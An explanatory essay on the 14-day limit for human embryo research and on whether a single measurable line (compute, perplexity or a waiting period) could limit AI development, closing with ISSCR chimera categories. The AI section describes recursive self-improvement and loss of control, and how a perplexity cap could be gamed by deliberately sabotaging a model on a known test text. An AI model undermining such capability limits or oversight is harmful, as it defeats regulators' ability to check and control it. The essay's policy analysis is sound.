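The chance to test the rule came in May 2016, when two teams published results on the same day. The first team, led from the University of Cambridge, used frozen embryos donated for the project. *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues* (Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team thawed the embryos, removed their outer shells and grew them in two nutrient mixtures, one after the other, using a method the team had developed in mice.

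Fertility clinics have come to prefer low oxygen levels, around 5%, for very young embryos. But after four days in culture, none of the 20 embryos that the team kept at 5% still had the pluripotent cells that go on to form the body, compared with 29 of the 59 kept at 21%. By day 11, embryos in the dish had formed a two-layered disc and the beginnings of the yolk sac without any contact with a mother's tissue. Biologists had not known that human embryos could organise themselves this way.

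In the longest cultures, three of five embryos developed correctly, and growth continued until day 12 or 13. Shahbazi and colleagues stopped at day 13 because of what they call the internationally recognised ethical limit. British law would have required them to stop a day later.

The second team worked at Rockefeller University in New York and had help from the head of the Cambridge group, Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz. *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* (Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 70% of the team's 91 embryos attached to the dish between days seven and eight. The embryos showed the main landmarks of normal development until day 12, and the team ended the experiment on day 14.

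American law did not require the New York team to stop by day 14. It bars federal money for research on human embryos, but the team used private funds. The team stopped because of professional guidelines and its university's rules. This is the best evidence from 2016 that scientists would respect the limit even when they could legally break it.

It is not very strong evidence, however. By day 14 the eight remaining embryos no longer bore any clear relation to normal embryos of that age. Deglincerti and colleagues suggest this was because they had grown them on a flat surface. The team would probably have learned little from a few more days, so the rule had only just started to constrain its research.

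The years since then are a better test of why the rule lasted. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos are failing, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. As of 2021, Matthews and colleagues found that scientists everywhere still appeared to respect the limit, whatever the law in their country. The rule has outlived the technical barrier by a decade. It can't have lasted that decade because scientists gave up little by following it, but in countries like Britain, fear of breaking the law might explain its survival as well as public trust does.

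The attitude of scientists and ethicists changed quickly. *Nature* published the New York results together with a commentary by Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston, who argued that it was time to reappraise the limit. Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* reported both. Wilkerson, who worked at the university, wanted scientists to educate the public about the possible benefits and work with regulators towards a new consensus. Calls to revise the rule thus came on the day it first restricted anyone's research, as we would expect if it had lasted only because it had restricted no one.

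### What the ISSCR changed in 2021

The ISSCR's guidelines are professional rules, not law, but many scientists, funders and journals follow them. The 2016 version sorted research by whether it needed ordinary review, needed specialised review or was prohibited. It prohibited culturing human embryos past 14 days, or past the primitive streak. The ISSCR removed that prohibition in 2021.

According to The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research explicitly allow embryo research up to 14 days, subject to specialised review by scientists and ethicists, but do not place research past 14 days in any category. The society instead called on national academies, scientific societies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about it.

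According to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*, recommendation 2.2.2.1 of the guidelines says that a specialised oversight process could approve particular projects if a country's public broadly supports such research and its laws and policies permit it. A scientist in Britain could not meet these conditions, because British law does not permit the research.

Some news reports treated the change as the end of the 14-day rule. Kathy Niakan, a biologist on the task force that revised the guidelines, told reporters that it was not a green light and that going past 14 days would still be irresponsible, and in many places illegal, according to Live Science's *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos*. Scientific American reported that her colleague Robin Lovell-Badge expected tougher review the longer a researcher wanted to grow an embryo.

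A letter reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ISSCR* objected that the society had dropped one limit without proposing another, so its guidelines no longer set any age limit for research on laboratory embryos. The letter accepted that people disagree about when an embryo becomes too developed for research, but argued that scientists had to acknowledge that such a point exists and show the public that they accept limits.

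Niakan was right about the immediate effect, because the change legalized nothing that had been illegal. But the critics were right about the text of the guidelines, which no longer sets a day on which scientists should stop. "Broad public support" is also much harder to check than a number of days, because somebody has to decide whom to ask, how to put the question and how much support is enough. The change probably matters most for private laboratories in the United States, where no law sets a limit and professional guidelines provided much of the restraint.

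The ISSCR could revise its rule through its own working groups, and it did so five years after the first embryos reached the limit. Only Parliament can change the British rule, and it has not done so in the ten years since embryos reached the limit. One comparison doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the British rule has lasted partly because amending a statute takes effort.

### The case for 28 days

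The most popular proposal is to double the limit. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos past 14 days, up to a maximum of 28. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference held by PET, a British charity that works on fertility and genetics (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024).

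British law also stops research when the primitive streak appears, so a 28-day limit would have no effect on its own. Thompson confirmed that Parliament would have to remove or change the streak rule as well. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, and an international group of experts has proposed a "roadmap" for moving to that limit.

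Scientists want the extra two weeks because they know so little about them. Supporters call this period a "black box" and hope that studying it would help explain miscarriages, infertility and congenital disorders. Much of what biologists believe about it comes from animals and from old slides of preserved embryos. Matthews and colleagues add that longer cultures could show how toxic chemicals affect an embryo and how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes.

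The closure of the neural tube could also replace the primitive streak as the visible sign to stop. Briefly's *Human embryo research* summarises a proposal to use it as a clear cut-off, on the grounds that researchers could study important stages before neurons and sensations arise. A 28-day limit would then keep most of what made the 14-day limit practical. The days would be just as easy to count, but the closure would have to be as easy to see in a living embryo as the streak is.

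Not all of the moral reasons for the 14-day limit would support a 28-day limit. By 28 days an embryo is well past the point where it could become twins, so anyone who took McLaren's argument from individuality seriously has a reason to object, though someone who worried only about pain may not. The choice between 14 and 28 days therefore depends partly on which of her arguments matters. The committee never had to decide this because both arguments led to roughly the same date.

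Supporters can also say that they are following Warnock's reasoning. Her committee's majority held that an embryo deserves some respect, but that people may weigh this against the benefits of research. There was little to gain from a later limit in 1984, because nobody could have used it, but there may be a lot to gain now. But if the limit moves whenever technology makes a later one useful, it's hard to see why it would stay at 28 days once embryos could survive that long. Matthews and colleagues think that new techniques and the promise of knowledge are necessary before anyone considers a change, but not enough to justify one.

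### Limits based on need

A limit could instead depend on whether scientists have any other way to learn the same thing. *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025) lists the main alternatives to growing embryos: existing tissue collections, animal research, and embryo models. Under such a limit, researchers could grow an embryo only through the stages they cannot study by any of these means. The limit would tighten as the alternatives improved, whereas people who press for a change to a fixed number of days tend to want only a higher one.

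British law already includes a partial test of need, since the HFEA must judge whether a project is necessary before it grants a licence. But a test of need has two problems as a replacement for the 14-day rule. First, experts would have to judge whether a mouse or a model is a good enough substitute, and they may disagree, so the public could no longer check the limit by counting days. Second, scientists would want to check the accuracy of a model of a 20-day embryo by comparing it with a real embryo of that age, which is what the limit is supposed to make unnecessary. Studies of monkeys or preserved tissue might partly avoid this second problem.

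Another option is to set no fixed limit and have a committee judge every project that would go past 14 days. Matthews and colleagues point out that this would need explicit criteria, committees with enough expertise and authority, and procedures open enough to earn public confidence. They also expect the familiar problem of different committees reaching different decisions about similar projects.

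### The case for leaving the rule alone

People who oppose all research that destroys embryos also oppose extending the 14-day limit, but there is a case for keeping it that does not depend on their view. Embryo research up to day 14 has been possible only since 2016, so scientists still have plenty to learn without going further. Research within the limit could help explain early pregnancy loss and improve IVF. It would also give the public better information for deciding whether to allow research beyond day 14.

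The most persuasive argument for keeping the limit is that dropping it would damage trust. Scientists agreed to the limit when it didn't restrict their work. If they abandon it as soon as it does, their opponents can reasonably conclude that the promise was worthless, and that the next one would be too. Matthews and colleagues report this worry and add that dropping the limit could undermine trust in science more widely. Even Zernicka-Goetz, whose group grew embryos to the limit, wanted no change without more rigorous debate. Warnock, who died in 2019, thought the limit should stay at 14 days for the time being.

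This is a good reason for scientists not to move the line by themselves, but a weaker reason for Parliament never to move it. Parliament made the rule after years of public argument, and changing it the same way would not break a promise.

### Where British law stands in 2026

The limit in Britain is still 14 days or the primitive streak. The HFEA's advice is not binding, and the government has announced no plan to change the law in response, according to Briefly.

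The HFEA thinks that the public would accept an extension if the research were strictly regulated. Its evidence includes earlier public discussions, such as the 2023 dialogue that PET's *Public open to doubling of 14 day limit on embryo research* describes. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is now running a larger exercise as part of its own review of the rule. This has included a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people, broadly representative of the British population, and conversations with groups that medical researchers often overlook. The council wants to give the government evidence about the options and what each would involve, and does not plan to argue for a particular outcome.

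The group overseeing the public dialogue met on 28 April 2026. The minutes (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5*, 2026) record that members advised including the views of people who wanted a lower limit or none at all in the report on the dialogue. They also asked whether participants had changed their minds during the dialogue, and why. Both requests are sensible because a finding that "the public supports an extension" may depend heavily on which choices the organisers offered and what they told people first.

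The council had hoped to finish by the middle of 2026 and later moved publication to the autumn, but the final report seems not to have appeared by the start of December. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a web page updated on 3 December, still presents three possible futures for the rule through fictional conversations. According to PET's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*, Danielle Hamm, the council's director, has warned that Britain risks falling behind in fertility research if its rules do not keep up with the science.

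### Embryo models have no day one

While people argued about the number of days, scientists found a way to study early development using embryo models, to which the limit did not clearly apply. These models start with stem cells, so there is no fertilisation from which to count. A team can also start a model partway through development, so after a week in the dish it might resemble an embryo much older than a week.

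The primitive streak does not solve the problem either. In 2021 Matthews and colleagues noted that, unlike embryos, embryo models do not pass through every stage in order. A model could imitate gastrulation, when an embryo's cells sort themselves into the layers that form the body, in under 14 days and without ever forming a streak. The 14-day rule may therefore never apply to it, although an ordinary embryo at that stage would be over the limit.

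Counting days works for an ordinary embryo because development always follows roughly the same timetable, so you can reliably infer its stage from its age. You can't do this with embryo models. Warnock's committee can hardly be blamed for not planning for them, because in 1984 anything that looked like a human embryo had come from an egg and a sperm.

The ISSCR responded in 2025 with new guidelines for embryo models. They dropped its earlier distinction between "integrated" models, which are meant to imitate the whole embryo, and "non-integrated" ones, which imitate only part of it. Every three-dimensional model now needs a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight (ISSCR, 2025). The guidelines prohibit putting any model in the uterus of a person or an animal, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it could survive.

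These rules firmly prohibit the most extreme cases but have no equivalent of day 14. For everything else, the endpoint depends on the project. This is more flexible than a fixed date, and probably has to be, since models differ so much in how they develop. But an outsider who wants to know whether a laboratory has gone too far must first find out what it proposed and what its overseers approved.

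British law does not cover embryo models. In 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network, published a voluntary code of practice for them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code as a first step but doubts that voluntary rules will be enough in the long run. If researchers made a model that could feel pain, for example, a public outcry might push the government or the courts to act hastily. The council wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally different and to ban the implantation of models for reproduction. It also proposes a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators could try out forms of oversight before settling on one.

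In Australia, a legal interpretation that applies the rules for embryos to embryo models has effectively halted research on the models, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Britain's old definition of an embryo left models out, but lawmakers in neither country had considered how much protection a model deserves.

Starr (2026), *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, presents an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for research on embryo models. A limit based on morally relevant features, such as a capacity for pain, would be closer to what people care about than a number of days. But it would be much harder to enforce, because someone would have to judge whether a cluster of cells in a dish had those features.

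## Could one measurable line limit AI as 14 days limits embryo research?

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a quantity that could limit AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. Laws in Europe and California already use a third quantity, the amount of computing used to train a model. All three are attempts at a bright line, a limit that anyone can check without exercising judgement.

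### What a bright line needs

The history of the 14-day rule suggests that a single measurable limit on AI would have to meet four conditions. Everyone who uses it must be able to measure the same thing and get the same answer. The quantity measured must track what people are worried about, or a laboratory could respect the limit and still do what they fear. Getting round the limit must be difficult, or at least visible. And people must agree on the limit before it stops anyone from doing something they badly want to do, because after that any number would favour some of them over others.

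The number of days since fertilisation passed all of these tests in 1984, long before anyone made an embryo model. None of the quantities proposed for AI passes them all.

| | Embryo age | Training compute | Perplexity | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone measures it alike | Yes | Mostly | Only with a shared text and an agreed unit | Days yes, starting point no |
| It tracks the concern | Yes, for ordinary embryos | Loosely, and less each year | Partly, because it leaves out post-training | It limits speed, not ability |
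| It is hard to get round | Yes, until embryo models | Partly | Doubtful | Only with inspectors inside the company |
| People set it before it binds | Yes, by decades | Partly | Nobody has set it yet | Yes, if they act soon |

### Training compute

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, ten times as many, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

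Crossing one of these figures obliges a developer to report, test or publish, but doesn't forbid anything. A badly chosen figure therefore leads to some needless paperwork or lets a model escape scrutiny. A figure that stopped development would have to be much better chosen.

Compute is the easiest of the three quantities to measure from outside. An inspector can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips a company used by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European figure and under the Californian one. The chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The inspector does not need to see the model or judge what it can do.

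The total does not measure how capable the resulting model is. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing needed in 2019 for the same result. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European figure, so the gain for frontier models may be quite different. But a fixed compute limit would almost certainly allow more capable models each year, and it would give companies a strong reason to find more ways to reduce the computing they need. Neither law counts the computing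 that a model does in use, although some recent gains came from letting models compute for longer at that stage.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had probably passed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations before the Act became law, whereas no known model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order when he signed it.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures a result of training and not an input to it, so better data and better methods show up in the score. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each of the *N* tokens in a test text, take the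 natural logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms and change the sign:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Engineers also call log-perplexity the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options.

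Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. He expects new transformative abilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. In that range, the model's perplexity is about 2, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next tokens is roughly one half.

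Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

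They would have to agree quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the scores that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about eleven months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Embryologists, by contrast, could not get even halfway to the 14-day limit in 1984, and did not reach it for another 32 years.

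Some of the acceleration may not be real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and that the company admits its test text is small. The text also comes entirely from OpenAI's own codebase, and newer models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved more at code than at anything else.

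### The same text in more tokens

Perplexity is an average per token, and each company decides how to split text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "chocolate" a probability of ¼. If the word is a single token, its log-perplexity is −ln ¼, or 1.39. Another company splits the word into "choco" and "late", and its model gives each piece a probability of ½. The whole word still has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, so the two models predict the text equally well. But the second model's average runs over two tokens, so its log-perplexity is −(ln ½ + ln ½) / 2, or 0.69. That puts the second model inside Pachocki's window, while the first is far outside it.

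Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing the total by the number of characters in the text removes the difference. The character count doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens.

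Agreeing on which text to test models on may be harder. OpenAI used private code, which it can hardly share with competitors. A public text soon ends up in training data, and a model predicts text it has already seen too well. A trusted outsider could keep a text secret and test every company's models on it, but the public would then have to trust the outsider's results, whereas the 14-day limit only requires counting days.

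Even on a single text, a more accurate model can get a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that greater confidence improves a model's perplexity only if accuracy rises enough to match. On a series of yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.33. A model that is right 92% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a worse log-perplexity, 0.55, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

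### What a fixed perplexity would let through

The larger problem is that perplexity measures only the base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but warns that it does not depend on reinforcement learning and that other rules would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

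Models with similar pretraining can differ widely in capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped the unusually large GPT-4.5 but might have let through nearly everything else that OpenAI released before 2026.

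A limit might also change what companies work on. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the time to find better training methods.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 30 November 2026) estimates how fast models improve when their base models get no better at predicting text. Ivanov fitted an equation to the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The equation predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.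 Capability at a fixed perplexity therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a cap on how well base models predict text, developers would need about two years to make one year's progress.

That assumption is doubtful, because no cap was in force when these companies built their models. Under a cap, they would move money and staff from pretraining to post-training, which could speed up the drift, although they might also run out of good ideas. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models at the frontier. But the estimate barely changes when Ivanov measures perplexity on web text or a miscellaneous mixture instead of code, which partly answers the complaint about OpenAI's test text.

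Embryo models fall outside the 14-day rule in a different way, because their day count never starts. But an ordinary embryo at day 14 is as developed today as it was in 1984, so regulators can leave the limit alone and write separate rules for embryo models. A perplexity limit would still apply to every new language model, but the same perplexity would correspond to more ability each year. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to keep the permitted level of ability constant, and with an interval as wide as Ivanov's, they could only guess by how much.

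Companies could also cheat by making a base model look worse than it is. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could game it by deliberately sabotaging its model on a known text.

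### A waiting period

Amodei's proposal, like the embryo rule, sets a limit in days. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and the stricter version Amodei wants in law, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first that an agency could lengthen substantially. Safety and security work can continue during Anthropic's wait, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, and the company describes the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another, though Amodei has said that Anthropic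 may extend its period.

Anthropic's rule happens to use the same number as the embryologists' rule, but it lets researchers start once day 14 is over, whereas embryologists have to stop at day 14.

The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A wait limits how quickly models can build on one another. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it works on the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four.

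The best argument for a fixed waiting period is that it restricts companies more as progress speeds up, whereas fixed limits on compute and perplexity restrict them less. At present, a 14-day wait makes little difference. For a company that takes four months to produce a generation of models, it adds at most 12% to the time. If AI cut the four months to one, the same wait would add almost half.

The mathematician Häggström is scornful of Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of AI. He calculates that if six more generations would take AI beyond the company's control, the waits would give the world 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. That figure assumes no progress during each wait, but people and older models can continue the research.

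A limit counted in days needs an agreed starting point. Embryo research can count from fertilisation, which happens once, but AI training has no clear end to count from, since developers often keep updating a model after its release. The rule also has to define which models it covers. Amodei's legal version would cover those with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might produce a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since a tool that finds mistakes in training code helps with both. All of this work happens inside the company, where an outsider could check it only with the kind of access that Amodei wants the law to give to embedded evaluators.

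### Settling a disagreement and preventing a harm

Even if engineers solved all of these problems and every company measured the same thing honestly, someone would still have to choose the number. The 14-day rule is least useful as a guide to that choice.

Warnock's committee chose the 14-day limit as a compromise between people who disagreed about what an embryo is. A limit of 13 or 15 days would have worked almost as well, because much of the benefit came from having a definite limit that most people could accept. When the aim is a compromise, people can make a number right, or right enough, by agreeing on it.

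A bridge's weight limit can't be set by agreement alone. If the bridge collapses under 15 tonnes, a 20-tonne limit won't make it safe, however widely the council consulted. AI capability thresholds are more like that weight limit than the 14-day rule. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.72 can already help someone make a pandemic virus, an agreed limit that allows models down to 0.70 protects nobody from that. The limit could even do harm, because people may stop worrying once a company reports that it is within it.

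Engineers can calculate how much load a bridge will bear and then add a safety margin, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Pachocki admits that he cannot predict this for the next abilities either.

The contrast with embryo research is only partial, however, because the 14-day limit also relied on a fact about harm, that an embryo without nerve cells cannot feel pain. If biologists had found working nerve cells at day ten, the limit would have been wrong, not just arbitrary. People who oppose all embryo research have always considered it too permissive.

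### Whether a badly placed line is better than none

A line in the wrong place can still help companies coordinate. Several might be willing to slow down if the others did, but they need a shared point at which to do it, and a visible point may be more useful than a better one they can't see. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's data partly because perplexity seemed a natural measure for such limits. Kaplan, despite the reservations, is eager to work on shared measures. Ivanov adds that a cap that only halved the speed of progress would be better than nothing, and might even slow it by the right amount.

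How useful an imperfectly placed limit is depends on how the danger grows. If each gain in ability makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, a limit in the wrong place still prevents some of the risk. But if people cannot regain control beyond some point, a limit set past that point is almost useless. Häggström fears the second case and compares the AI companies to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop, not just slow down. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

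Slowing down would help Häggström's driver if someone in the car could use the extra time to find out where the edge is. The milestone in Pachocki's proposal therefore matters at least as much as the number. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or will find out soon. He also objects that a limit on finished models lets better methods accumulate during the pause, and whoever ends the pause or steals the methods could then use them. He would rather cap the computing power companies can use, and his second choice is a delay before deployment.

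### Who could draw the line

Verity Harding, who advised British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg before working in AI, wants people and their governments to decide, and offers Warnock as an example. Her book *AI Needs You* argues that people reached a collective agreement on the space race, IVF and the internet, and that in each case it prevented problems or improved the technology. In Harding's account of the British case, as Williams recounts it in *Book Review*, a commission consulted widely and Thatcher's government set up a regulator after some years of delay.

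The example suits her argument in one respect, because nobody on Warnock's committee worked directly on IVF, so opponents could not easily dismiss the 14 days as a number the industry had picked for itself. But the numbers now proposed for AI come from the chief scientist of one leading company and the chief executive of another.

Williams, a canon of Exeter Cathedral, agrees that people and governments should set the limits but finds Harding's examples unconvincing. He questions how much one country's experience can teach about a global industry, and worries about how long Britain took. He also doubts that companies with so much profit to gain will accept regulation. Aylett, in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, a review for the socialist newspaper the *Morning Star*, calls the book useful but politically blind.

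The objection about a single country is serious because a limit on AI would be a safeguard, while the 14-day limit is a compromise. Britain could keep that compromise while Germany banned embryo research and the United States set no federal limit on privately funded work, because an embryo in a foreign laboratory harms no one in Britain. A cyberattack or an engineered virus can cross borders, so a British limit on AI would protect British people only from models built in Britain.

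The objection about time is at least as strong. Parliament passed its law eight years after the government announced Warnock's inquiry. Eight years before Amodei published his essay, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. Even the two years the committee needed would be a long time for AI. At its 2026 rate, log-perplexity would fall as far in two years as it would have in fourteen at the earlier rate. Britain filled the gap before the law passed with a voluntary licensing body, which was easy because no scientist could yet have broken the limit.

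OpenAI once held that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, though it did not yet know how to design a process for this. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that these limits should evolve, and that developers should pass each successive threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress but gave no figure. In a commentary of the same name, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

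Downes is too hard on the second principle, which would make developers prove their case before going further. His criticism of the first principle is fair, because nobody can break an evolving limit that has no number. Perplexity is also an odd choice for a limit set relative to human ability. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, including models that could do very little else, so the score does not show how far a model exceeds people at anything that matters.

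Amodei's waiting period would last a set number of days, which an agency outside the companies could increase. But the agency would need a law to give it that power, and until Congress passes one, the only waiting period in force is the 14 days that Anthropic set for itself and can end whenever it likes.

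## How are chimera experiments sorted into allowed, reviewed and barred?

A time limit suits embryos because they all develop along roughly the same path, which chimeras do not. A mouse with human liver cells and a monkey with human brain cells may be the same age and contain the same share of human cells, but the monkey is much more troubling. Scientists and regulators have therefore sorted chimera experiments by type, leaving most to ordinary laboratory rules, sending some to specialists for review and barring a few.

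The best-known scheme, from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), dates from 2021. The society's 2025 update to its *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* changed only the rules for embryo models.

### The five ISSCR categories

| Category | What the researcher must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Follow the laboratory's ordinary rules, with no specialised review | Putting human cells into an animal after birth; growing most organoids in a dish |
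| 1B | Report the work to the specialised oversight body, which does not normally review it further | Putting human pluripotent stem cells into an animal embryo that stays in a dish |
| 2 | Get approval from the specialised body before starting | Putting such cells into an animal embryo or fetus that develops in a uterus; growing human embryos for up to 14 days |
| 3A | Not do it for now | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo; having a baby from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells |
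| 3B | Not do it | Breeding chimeras that could carry human eggs and sperm; placing a chimeric embryo in a woman or an ape |

A chimera experiment's category depends most on whether the embryo is used to start a pregnancy. An experiment in which a researcher injects human stem cells into a pig embryo and keeps it in a dish is in Category 1B. Transferring the same embryo to a sow moves the experiment to Category 2, where the researcher needs a compelling scientific reason and must show that no alternative would do. Most of the possible harms require the transfer, because an embryo in a dish can't grow into an animal that suffers, behaves oddly or breeds.

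The host species can rule out an experiment. The ISSCR bars researchers from placing a chimeric embryo in an ape, even if the embryo contains very few human cells. The ban covers gibbons as well as chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Researchers may use monkeys only if they couldn't answer their question using a species more distant from humans.

According to the guidelines, human eggs or sperm in an animal's gonads are not a significant concern as long as the animal does not breed. Ye and colleagues, who made the Macau mice, write that the guidelines prohibit such cells, but the prohibition is on breeding. A researcher can therefore comply by keeping the animals apart, without proving that no human cell reached the gonads.

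An experiment stays in Category 1A even if it puts human nerve cells into an animal's brain after birth, but the animal research committee must include someone who knows stem cell or developmental biology. The researcher should first establish how normal animals of that species behave, then run a small pilot study and keep watching for differences. The committee can change the experiment while it is under way or withdraw the animals.

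This part of the guidelines does not distinguish newborn animals from adults, which is questionable. *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology*, a 2026 review, warns that human nerve cells are particularly likely to affect brain function if they are introduced before or just after birth, while the brain is still forming. The Stanford mice received their human tissue at that age, and it connected with the nervous system, as Delange reported in *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (2026). The experiment still falls in Category 1A, along with growing ordinary stem cells in a dish. Sergiu Pașca, who led the team, told reporters that it had taken "extraordinary measures in terms of ethical oversight", Cara reports, but the guidelines did not require a specialised review.

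### "Not now" and "not at all"

The ISSCR tells scientists not to do experiments in categories 3A and 3B, but for different reasons. An experiment is in 3A because it is currently unsafe or raises unresolved ethical questions, though the ISSCR accepts that there may be good reasons to do it later. For example, a person whose childhood cancer treatment left them infertile might one day have a child from eggs or sperm grown from their own stem cells.

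Scientists can still do research related to an experiment prohibited under Category 3A. For example, they may not start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but they can apply under Category 2 to edit embryos in the laboratory and study how often the editing goes wrong. If the results are good enough and society has settled the ethical questions, the ISSCR could move the prohibited experiment to another category.

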